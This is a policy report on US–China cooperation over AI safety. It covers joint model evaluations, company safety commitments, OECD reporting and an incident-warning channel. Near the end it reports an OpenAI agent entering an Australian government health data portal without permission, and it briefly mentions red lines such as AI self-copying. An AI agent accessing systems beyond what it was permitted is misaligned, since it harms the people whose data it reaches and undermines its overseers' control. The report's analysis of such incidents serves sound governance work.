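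Neither country has a single office that could rule on the results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and armed forces with an interest in the subject, as well as networks such as CnAISDA, and says that Beijing has no clearly empowered body to evaluate frontier risks. In Washington, several agencies are competing for the role. An executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating cyber risks, but companies take part voluntarily. As a result, there might be no official in either capital with a duty to act on a joint finding, even a sound one.

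### Whether the network excluded China

Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings in November 2024, but only as individuals. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, reported three explanations for this that observers had offered in private. China might have been slow to set up an institute, the organisers might have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials might have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina could not establish which was right, but thought the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason.

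That reason disappeared when CnAISDA launched, but the network still had the same ten members in July 2026. Neither side seems to have announced an application, an invitation or a refusal. American politics would make an invitation difficult. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, told the San Francisco meeting in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road", according to TIME.

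CnAISDA has meanwhile invited foreigners to its own events, including a closed workshop on evaluating frontier AI in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. The more than 70 participants included members of delegations from the United States, Britain, Singapore and South Korea, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, 2026). All four countries belong to the network, but the organisers did not list any of its institutes as present. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated tests and called for shared standards and reproducible evaluations.

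Britain, as coordinator, could easily return the invitation. The network already meets alongside research conferences and brings in companies and civil society groups, so it could invite two Chinese testers to a session on comparing results. The United States would only have to refrain from objecting. The session would achieve nothing if the Chinese side sent diplomats instead of testers, or if the members held all the useful discussion elsewhere.

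### What joint exercises have found

Members of the network have run three joint exercises and learned mainly that it is difficult for two institutes to get the same result.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in late 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to invent facts about a text it was given. Small differences in method changed the scores. Techniques for making a model cheaper to run also changed them, so two institutes could unknowingly test different versions of the same model.

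Singapore's institute led a larger exercise in early 2025. Testers put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Cantonese, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. The testers also used AI models to grade the answers, but the grades did not always match those given by humans. The testers concluded that translators must adapt prompts to local circumstances and that human graders need clearer instructions.

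In July 2025 members moved on to testing AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The members concentrated on problems of method rather than ranking the models. The published accounts of the two exercises in 2025 list nine participants, every member except the United States, so a Chinese institute would not have worked with an American one even if it had been invited.

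The network's 2026 guide addresses some of these problems by recommending that evaluators record the settings they used to produce answers and the criteria they used to score them. Singapore's institute added that a finished product may behave differently from the model inside it, because the developer adds instructions, filters and tools. France's institute advised testers to determine beforehand which decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

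### Choosing a subject

Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of Chinese and American documents is the most systematic guide to subjects on which the two countries might work together. They took government documents from two existing collections, one of them compiled by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, and added papers from leading companies. They went through each document line by line and assigned passages to a list of risks and ways of governing them, which produced 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two researchers separately graded the overlap on each topic as strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it diverged.

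The overlap on testing itself was moderate. Both countries want standard evaluations before and after release, but the tests differ because China emphasises content control. Both require or encourage adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The Americans favour outside auditors, while in the Chinese documents outside auditors are an option for companies that lack their own testers. The overlap was strong on using AI to improve safety, for example by finding flaws in software or helping with evaluations.

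The grades measure agreement, not importance, and the researchers warn that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a summary from Oxford, also explain that they set aside topics too sensitive to discuss. They recommend different settings for different subjects:

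- The two governments would discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep them from terrorists and other non-state actors.
- Standards bodies and companies would work on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, and would keep to the safety of commercial products.
- Industry groups would include Chinese companies in their work on labelling AI-generated content.
- Unofficial dialogues would take up newer ideas, such as using AI to evaluate AI.

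They add that many of these discussions could take place at the AI summits.

*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), written for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, sets out four options. The most relevant here is to bring more scientists into unofficial talks, including those that officials attend in a private capacity (known as Track 1.5). Camp and Bachman want the national laboratories, particularly Sandia's own Cooperative Monitoring Center, to organise some of these talks. Sandia has an interest in recommending itself, but it does have experts who understand both weapons and confidentiality. The other options are official talks on military AI, a meeting of the two leaders and, if relations with China become too poor, closer work with Britain and Japan.

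In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that government experts meet regularly to exchange methods for testing models and reducing their risks. Neither side would have to make concessions in return for the other's actions. The exchange would cover cyberattacks, weapons and serious failures of reliability, but not chip controls, pressure on China over open-source models or Chinese access to American models. Such access is a current issue because Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. Chris McGuire has proposed agreements that would limit AI development in both countries, but MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments must first rebuild some trust.

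| Proposal | Who would meet | Place of testing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025 | Officials, standards bodies, companies or scientists, depending on the subject | Officials discuss dangerous capabilities; standards bodies handle reliability | American evidence from before January 2025 |
| Camp and Bachman, 2025 | Scientists and laboratory staff, with some officials | One of several technical subjects | Results may not reach policymakers |
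| MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026 | Government technical experts, regularly | A central subject, without bargaining | Each side must send people who can discuss it |

All three proposals depend on technical experts, and none requires a treaty or Chinese membership of the network. They differ most over dangerous capabilities, which two of them would bring to officials early on. This is the most important subject, but also the one on which each side has the most to hide. Reliability is a better subject for a first joint test because both governments define it in much the same way and companies in both countries sell products that must be reliable.

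The disadvantage is that the two sides might never move on to anything harder. They could guard against this by agreeing at the start on a date to decide whether to attempt a second test, such as one on resistance to fraud.

### One test in English and Mandarin

Suppose CAISI and CAICT want to know whether AI models give dangerous advice about medicines and household emergencies, and whether they do so more often in one language than in the other. Each institute writes 250 questions in its own language, and bilingual staff translate them so that all 500 are available in both languages. Some must also be adapted to the country. For instance, a correct answer tells someone in the United States to call 911 and someone in Beijing to call 120.

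The institutes choose two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, and each runs them on its own computers, so no company has to hand over anything and neither institute needs access to the other's systems. Each institute asks both models every question five times in each language, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. This produces 10,000 answers per institute. Graders use written rules with examples in both languages, and mark an answer unsafe if following it could seriously injure someone.

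The institutes exchange the questions, translations and grading rules before testing begins. They also agree on the exact version of each model, the instructions it receives, how much randomness to allow and the software that runs it. Afterwards they exchange all the answers and grades. They publish the questions only at the end, because a developer could otherwise train a model on them.

Neither institute shares its tests for weapons or cyberattacks, its methods of defeating safeguards, or anything a company has told it in confidence. Canada's institute has argued for the same limits within the network, favouring openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods but not about sensitive test questions or details of successful attacks. The joint test questions also avoid politics, so the results would not show how either model treats subjects that Chinese censors restrict.

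Before exchanging results, each institute sends them to a third party, so that neither can adjust its figures after seeing the other's. Singapore's institute is a good candidate because it has already led a test in both English and Chinese. The third party reruns a tenth of the questions, and its graders mark a sample of answers without knowing which model or institute produced them. Singapore depends on American licences for its chips, so CAICT should be able to propose a second checker.

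The institutes could count their results as matching if their figures for each model in each language differ by no more than three percentage points. If a model gives unsafe advice about one time in ten, chance alone should seldom produce a gap of more than about two points, because both institutes use the same questions. A gap of more than three points would mean that they had done something differently, and they would have a month to find out what.

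A bad score for either model would not be a failure, since finding bad scores is the purpose of the test. The project would have failed in any of these cases:

- The institutes cannot explain a gap above the limit, so neither can rely on the other's results.
- One of them delays or changes the report because its own country's model did badly.
- The questions are so easy that both models score almost perfectly in both languages.
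- Either government cites the result to justify a trade restriction or a ban.

The last of these is the hardest to prevent, because CAISSI cannot bind the rest of the American government. But CAISSI has already published assessments of Chinese models without China's help, so a joint test on household safety would add little to the arguments for restrictions. Through the joint test, CAICT could see how the figures were produced and dispute them before publication.

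If CAISI's lawyers or political superiors refused to let it take part, a national laboratory or an American university could run the English side. The results would carry less official weight, but the two sides would still learn whether they could reproduce each other's work.

### Whether testing together reveals too much

Critics of joint testing argue that evaluation methods reveal capabilities. This concern has some merit, apart from the general argument about helping a rival. Test questions about weapons show what the people who wrote them consider dangerous. The methods testers use to bring out a model's full ability could help someone else make a model more dangerous. Results can also reveal a company's progress on an unreleased model.

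These dangers are greater in some tests than in others. General advice on measurement reveals very little, and the institutes already publish it. AISI has made its testing software, Inspect, freely available since 2024, and any Chinese evaluator can read the network's guide. The guide's advice on getting the best performance from a model is the part closest to the critics' concern, but it is already public, so withholding it from CnAISDA would make no difference.

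The critics are mostly right about tests of dangerous capabilities. CAISI and CAICT should not exchange test questions about weapons or working cyberattacks, but they could still cooperate by discussing in general terms how to decide that a model is too dangerous to release, how many attempts a tester should make, and when to call in an outside specialist. Each would then run its own tests in private. As a result, neither could check the other's findings on the most important risks, and a government could say that a model had passed without proving it.

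A security review should change very little in the test on household emergencies. If the reviewers removed most of it, the institutes would have chosen the wrong subject.

China has similar worries. Tests of a Chinese model could expose weaknesses that an American agency might exploit, and CAISI's duty to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials. Testing models that are already public reduces this problem for both sides.

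### From unofficial to official exchange

Scientists and former officials from the two countries have met for years without waiting for their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have held twelve rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by a recent graduate. Private foundations fund the talks. The two sides published a joint glossary giving the American and Chinese meanings of terms in 2024 and updated it in January 2026.

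The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical and have brought together leading researchers, including Yao and Yoshua Bengio, five times since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and helping to develop weapons. At a conference in Singapore in 2025, a wider group of 88 signatories from 11 countries, including Chinese researchers, agreed on priorities for safety research.

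CnAISDA is the best evidence that this work has influenced a government. Yao and Xue had both signed statements from the International Dialogues. In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese safety institute after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it, and China had one eight months later. Singer and colleagues conclude that ideas from abroad helped a small group of Chinese experts make their case at home. But they also think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, which would explain why the association represents China abroad and does not test models.

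This work has had much less visible effect in Washington. The China Focus essay found no way for the joint glossary to reach NIST's standards work, even though it considers the glossary's definitions more precise than the US government's. The Americans who attend the unofficial talks and those who advise Congress on competition with China mostly belong to different organisations and depend on different donors. Chinese experts have closer links to their government, which makes them more useful as messengers but less convincing as independent scientists.

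The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, also drew little on this experience. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted to politics and trade. Many Chinese scientists had spent years discussing AI risks with Americans, but Beijing did not build its delegation around them. The leaders' agreement that November to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons came after years of unofficial discussions, but nobody has shown that those discussions led to it.

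China Focus proposes that each national standards body appoint someone to follow the unofficial talks. This would cost almost nothing, and NIST and its Chinese counterpart could begin with a few terms that testers need from the glossary, such as "reliability" and "adversarial testing". The governments could also include scientists from the unofficial talks in their official delegations. If, after a year, neither standards body has used any of the joint definitions and official talks again pair American engineers with Chinese diplomats, the scientists will have built good relations with one another but not yet a channel between their governments.

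## Comparable safety commitments from companies

Joint tests need the consent of both governments, but companies can test their own models and promise to act on the results without government approval. American and Chinese firms signed the same commitments at the Seoul summit, and Chinese firms made a second set at home. The OECD publishes companies' reports on how they manage AI risks, but firms based in China cannot file them.

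### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, and Mistral AI, Cohere, Samsung, Naver and Zhipu from elsewhere, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the absence of other Chinese companies a substantial limitation. The British government added more signatories on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. They included more Chinese companies, among them MiniMax, according to MLex (2025). The Longterm Wiki, a third-party site, puts the total at 20 organisations.

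Each company promised to assess the risks of its models throughout their life cycle and to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable. It would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit with these thresholds and the measures that would keep its models below them. If the measures were not enough, it would not develop or deploy the model. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent until its safeguards reliably prevented this.

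Companies choose their own thresholds, so two of them could honour the same promise with very different limits. No official body checks the frameworks.

### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). CAICT, the government research body that also evaluates models, runs the alliance's secretariat. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The English list calls the last two "DeepQuest" and "Shanghai Xiyu".

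The Chinese signatories promised to appoint someone responsible for safety, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about a model's limits, and do safety research. These promises only partly match the Seoul ones, although AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that they closely mirror them. The Chinese companies promised to set "realistic" risk baselines, but did not promise to publish them or to hold back a model that exceeded one. Their testing clause emphasises reasoning and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, and does not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

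CnAISDA's revised text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), came closer to the Seoul commitments. It added promises to guard against the misuse of AI in high-risk situations and to share risk assessment methods with other countries, but it still had no promise to stop. The research bodies that make up CnAISDA launched this version, so companies that signed in 2024 have not necessarily accepted the additions. CAICT said it would follow up with the signatories through disclosure and testing.

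### The OECD's Hiroshima reports

The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI later that year. The code lists 11 actions, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on them. The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code at the Paris summit in February 2025. The original version had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an independent review of the first reports. Version 2.0, released in May 2026, keeps the seven sections but adds multiple-choice answers, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

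The OECD estimates in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that the form takes only three to four hours to complete. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but the OECD does not verify the substance of the answers. It can remove an organisation from its list for failing to report for more than a year or for acting in a way that contradicts its report.

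By 30 November 2026 the OECD's register held 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 from the second. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had filed in both rounds. Google had filed at least once, although its name is missing from the register. Amazon filed in October 2025 but had not renewed its report, and Meta and xAI had never filed. According to the OECD (2026), Mistral AI pledged in May 2026 to report, but it had not done so six months later. The register also includes organisations that do not build frontier AI, such as a Korean preparatory school and the Paris transport operator.

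No Chinese company has filed a report, and those based in China are not eligible. To file, an organisation must be based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI or an Adherent to the AI Recommendation, a rule the OECD kept in version 2.0. A subsidiary in Singapore might qualify, but its report might not cover the parent company's models. If China adhered to the Recommendation, all of its developers would become eligible, which is a more practical reason to adhere than a general statement of principle.

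| | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments | OECD reporting framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 16 companies at first, about 20 since February 2025; some Chinese | 17 Chinese companies | Companies and other organisations from eligible countries; none from China |
| What they must publish | A safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk | Safety practices and each model's abilities and limits; no thresholds | Answers to every question; no thresholds |
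| Who checks | No official body | CAICT has promised disclosure and testing | The OECD checks eligibility, completeness and links |
| What happens on a breach | Nothing beyond criticism | No stated penalty | Possible removal from the OECD's list |

### What the companies did

At least 12 companies had safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to an update to Bengio's report that the UK government published. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, reviewed five American and three Chinese developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found published frameworks from all five American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) but none from the Chinese ones (Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek). Zhipu had therefore not kept its Seoul promise more than a year after the Paris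 summit.

DeepSeek then published a risk policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek places each unreleased model in one of three tiers:

- L1 models are less capable than the strongest models whose weights are already public, and DeepSeek may release them after a safety assessment.
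- L2 models equal or exceed the strongest public ones, so they need further analysis, safeguards and the approval of a new ethics committee of at least seven people.
- L3 models match the best models that companies keep closed. DeepSeek may release their weights only if the committee approves and an assessment shows that the remaining risks are well below its red lines.

DeepSeek says it will not release a model whose risks are unacceptable, which is closer to the Seoul commitments than anything the Chinese alliance has asked of its members. But its risk tiers depend on what competitors have released. If another company publishes the weights of a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's model could drop to L1 without becoming any safer.

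American companies too have made their promises depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing what rivals might do. Its reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Seoul commitments contain no exception for competition, so a company would break them if it released a model above its threshold because a rival had done so.

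The institute scored nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng, who has been China's nominee to Bengio's advisory panel, gave each company a letter grade in each area. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Published framework |
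|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 (D-) | D- | None by June 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | None by June 2026 |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | December 2026, after the review |

The ninth company, France's Mistral AI, came last with 0.33, and xAI scored below two of the Chinese firms, so the gap is not simply between American companies and the rest. Small differences mean little, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. Companies also get credit on two indicators for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The reviewers thought Zhipu's and Alibaba's grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation, not the companies' own initiative.

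SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, instead counted published safety test results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only 31 models had a published result specific to that model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have tested many of the others privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American firms, and the 857 presumably include many minor models. More tellingly, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

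The first round of OECD reports was harder to compare. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of 24 organisations described company-wide practices, while most of the others mixed company-wide practices with details of particular models. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. The OECD (2025) concluded from them that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced practices, but it relied on the firms' own accounts.

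### How DeepSeek would answer the OECD's questions

DeepSeek is a good test case for the form because its new policy already covers several of the questions. The answers here are predictions based on the original questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.

**Defining risks.** DeepSeek could list its four kinds of risk and three tiers. Google DeepMind's answer would be similar, since its framework also covers manipulation and AI that does not follow its makers' intentions. DeepSeek might add the categories in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. That framework separates risks inherent in AI from those of its use and its wider effects.

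DeepSeek says it carries out safety assessments and adversarial testing during development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. An American firm would say much the same, but OpenAI could name more outside testers. DeepSeek's policy only allows its committee to invite external experts when necessary. DeepSeek may later be able to cite results from a state-led safety benchmark. Chinese authorities had begun to build it by July 2026, according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026).

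**Protecting model weights.** OpenAI and Anthropic would explain how they keep their weights secret, while DeepSeek would explain how it protects weights until it publishes them. On the form, companies would also explain how they deal with misuse after release. DeepSeek's answer to that question would be weaker because it cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

The form includes a question on whether public documents include the details and results of safety evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI could link to reports on particular models. DeepSeek could link to its policy but would probably have few test results to show.

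**Labelling AI content.** Both sides could answer yes. Google would describe its watermarks, while DeepSeek would cite the Chinese rules that require labels.

#### Where the law would interfere

Chinese law would let DeepSeek describe its committee and its tests, but would restrict what it could say about software flaws. Rules in force since 2021 forbid anyone who finds an undisclosed flaw from sharing it with a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. DeepSeek could still describe how it handles flaws without giving examples, as a cautious American firm would.

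The OECD can also ask for non-public supporting information, and may remove a company that does not respond in time. DeepSeek might need official approval before sending internal records abroad, so the OECD could remove it for obeying Chinese law. The OECD could avoid this by accepting and publishing a written statement that the law prevents disclosure.

A Chinese company could file despite American sanctions, but they would affect some of its answers. Because Zhipu is on the Entity List, it would probably have few American outside experts or research partners to list on the form.

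### Getting comparable answers

Chinese companies could answer the OECD's questions without joining its register. CAICT could ask the alliance's members for answers and publish them in Chinese and English. The questions are public, so this would need no decision by OECD members, and the American reports are already available for comparison. The main danger is that companies would describe the law instead of their own conduct. The exercise will have failed if the answers name no model, test or responsible official, or repeat the previous year's text.

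The OECD could go further and accept reports from any G20 country, separately listing those from countries that have not adhered to the Recommendation. American officials might object that a Chinese company could use the OECD's name to advertise claims that nobody had checked. That concern is fair, but it applies to American companies too, and the OECD already states that listing is not an endorsement. If members refuse, the Chinese answers can stay on CAICT's website. If they agree but only small Chinese consultancies submit reports, the change will add no information about frontier AI.

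Both routes would work better with fewer questions. For its most capable model, each company could report:

- the threshold at which it would stop development or release;
- the person or committee with the power to stop it;
- the date and result of the latest test against that threshold;
- whether anyone outside the company had repeated the test;
- any change to the threshold since the last report, and the reason.

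Companies may resist, since some participants in the OECD's first round told University of Tokyo researchers that they opposed scoring or ranking the reports. The Geneva summit in June 2027 would be a natural deadline, and the Seoul signatories should go first because they have already promised to publish thresholds. If a company raised a threshold just after its model reached it, that would be the clearest sign that the promise does not constrain the company.

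## Warning each other of serious AI incidents

Companies publish safety reports months after the events they describe, too late to help a government whose hospitals a foreign AI system has just disrupted. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. By early December neither had said publicly who would run it or which incidents it would cover. The two governments could use parts of the OECD's existing definitions of an AI incident and of its format for reporting one.

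### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The US government said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese government said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese companies and argued for the UN as the main forum for AI governance. The two governments held no second round before President Biden left office.

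When Biden and Xi met in Peru on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, but they created no way to check compliance.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that officials now had to carry out the consensus the presidents had reached on a range of issues at the first two meetings, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The AI talks resumed a few days before the Washington summit, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to China's commerce ministry.

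The White House published its account of the September agreement late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | The two countries "established" an SI dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026"; a channel for "SI incidents" | The two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026"; a channel for "AI incidents" |
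| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent on television: humans always involved in military decisions that use SI | More cooperation against AI safety risks; AI always under human control |

The American and Chinese texts from September differ little, though a meeting in October would have met the terms of only the American text. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept calling it AI.

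The accounts of Shenzhen differ much more. Bessent mentioned two rules in one sentence, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". An army could follow the second rule while routinely breaking the first. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raised the related question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. China's account contains no specific limit on military systems, so Chinese officials could say they had promised only what they already support.

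The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covers far less than the Shenzhen understanding, but both governments published it and it concerns one identifiable decision. For the Shenzhen understanding to carry as much weight, the two governments need to publish it in the same words. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

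### Whether the November round met

Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News then reported that both governments had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November. No other outlet gave that date, and the report came out before the 27th.

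There is no public evidence that the round took place. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI*, relying on the South China Morning Post, reports that in early December the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

The lack of an announcement about the AI round is significant because China's commerce ministry announces smaller meetings promptly. A Chinese and American working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry announced it the next day, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. Either the AI round did not take place or it produced nothing the two sides wanted to publish. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Xi is expected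 to see Trump again.

Trade disputes may also have taken up time set aside for AI, since the same two officials handle both subjects. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

Military talks went better that month. The two defence departments' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, days after the new American chip rule, to review how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. They also agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

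An AI channel could have a similar yearly review. The channel should probably not run through the armed forces, because a civilian company's accident would look more like an attack if a military officer reported it.

### What the two governments have left open

The September texts do not define an incident. Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents, but neither text contains that word.

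In comments to VOA, American specialists suggested different thresholds for a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites in the other country without permission. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

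Chan's threshold would produce few warnings, all about damage already done, while Triolo's would produce many more, including some about entries that harmed nobody.

The governments have not said who would staff the channel. Bessent and He can lead a dialogue that meets every few months, but senior economic officials are poorly placed to handle an urgent call about a malfunctioning AI agent. Triolo suggested using technical staff in existing AI safety bodies or new regulators. Sisson thought that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. The channel therefore needs technical staff on duty at all times and a rule for when they must alert senior officials immediately.

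It is also unclear what happens after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. The government that receives one might offer help, demand more information or retaliate. At a minimum, it should confirm receipt within hours, say whether it has found any damage and name a contact. Neither side should have to promise more than that at first.

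### The OECD's definitions and reporting framework

The OECD published its terms in May 2024 in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. An **AI incident** is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
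- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An **AI hazard** is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so. A **serious AI incident** involves a more severe form of the harms that define an incident, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The OECD sets no numerical threshold for "serious", so two governments could use the same definition and still disagree about a case.

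The definitions were meant for recording and comparing harm, not for preventing a crisis. They are too broad for a bilateral channel in some cases and too narrow in others. The classifications below are one interpretation of the definitions, and officials might classify cases differently.

| Event | OECD term | Should the other government get a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent shuts down a hospital abroad and a patient dies | Serious incident | Yes, immediately |
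| An agent enters a foreign government's website and does no known damage | Hazard or incident, depending on what it read | Yes, because it could look like espionage |
| Thieves copy the weights of a frontier model | Hazard at most | Probably, although the owner may resist admitting it |
| AI trading systems cause a market crash | Serious incident if the losses are large | Yes, though financial regulators could do it better |
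| A shop's chatbot reveals one customer's address | Incident | No |

In February 2025 the OECD published a common format for reporting AI incidents in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. Its 29 criteria are in eight groups, which cover basic facts (such as a title, a description and dates), the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model, the system's task and any other useful information. Adoption is voluntary, and governments can add their own rules. The OECD also runs a public monitor that collects incidents from news reports.

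### The Australian portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health data portal without permission. The government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Australia is an American ally, so the delay caused embarrassment rather than a military alert. A Chinese ministry in the same position might have suspected an American intelligence operation.

A report in the OECD's format could look like this. Several entries would have to come from OpenAI or Australian investigators, and those gaps are as important as the entries anyone can fill in.

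| Group of criteria | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident metadata | AI agent entered a government health data portal without permission; Australia; 18 June 2026; government informed 10 September 2026 |
| Harm details | Hazard at first; an incident if the agent read personal records or changed data; severity for Australian investigators to settle |
| People and planet | The agency that runs the portal; patients, if the records identified them |
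| Economic context | Public administration and health |
| Data and input | For OpenAI: whether its training data or the instructions it gave contributed |
| AI model | Made by OpenAI; for OpenAI: name, version and whether the model was on public release |
| Task and output | An agent acting with little supervision; for OpenAI: the task it had been given |
| Other information | For OpenAI: when it first knew, how it stopped the agent and whether the agent entered other sites |

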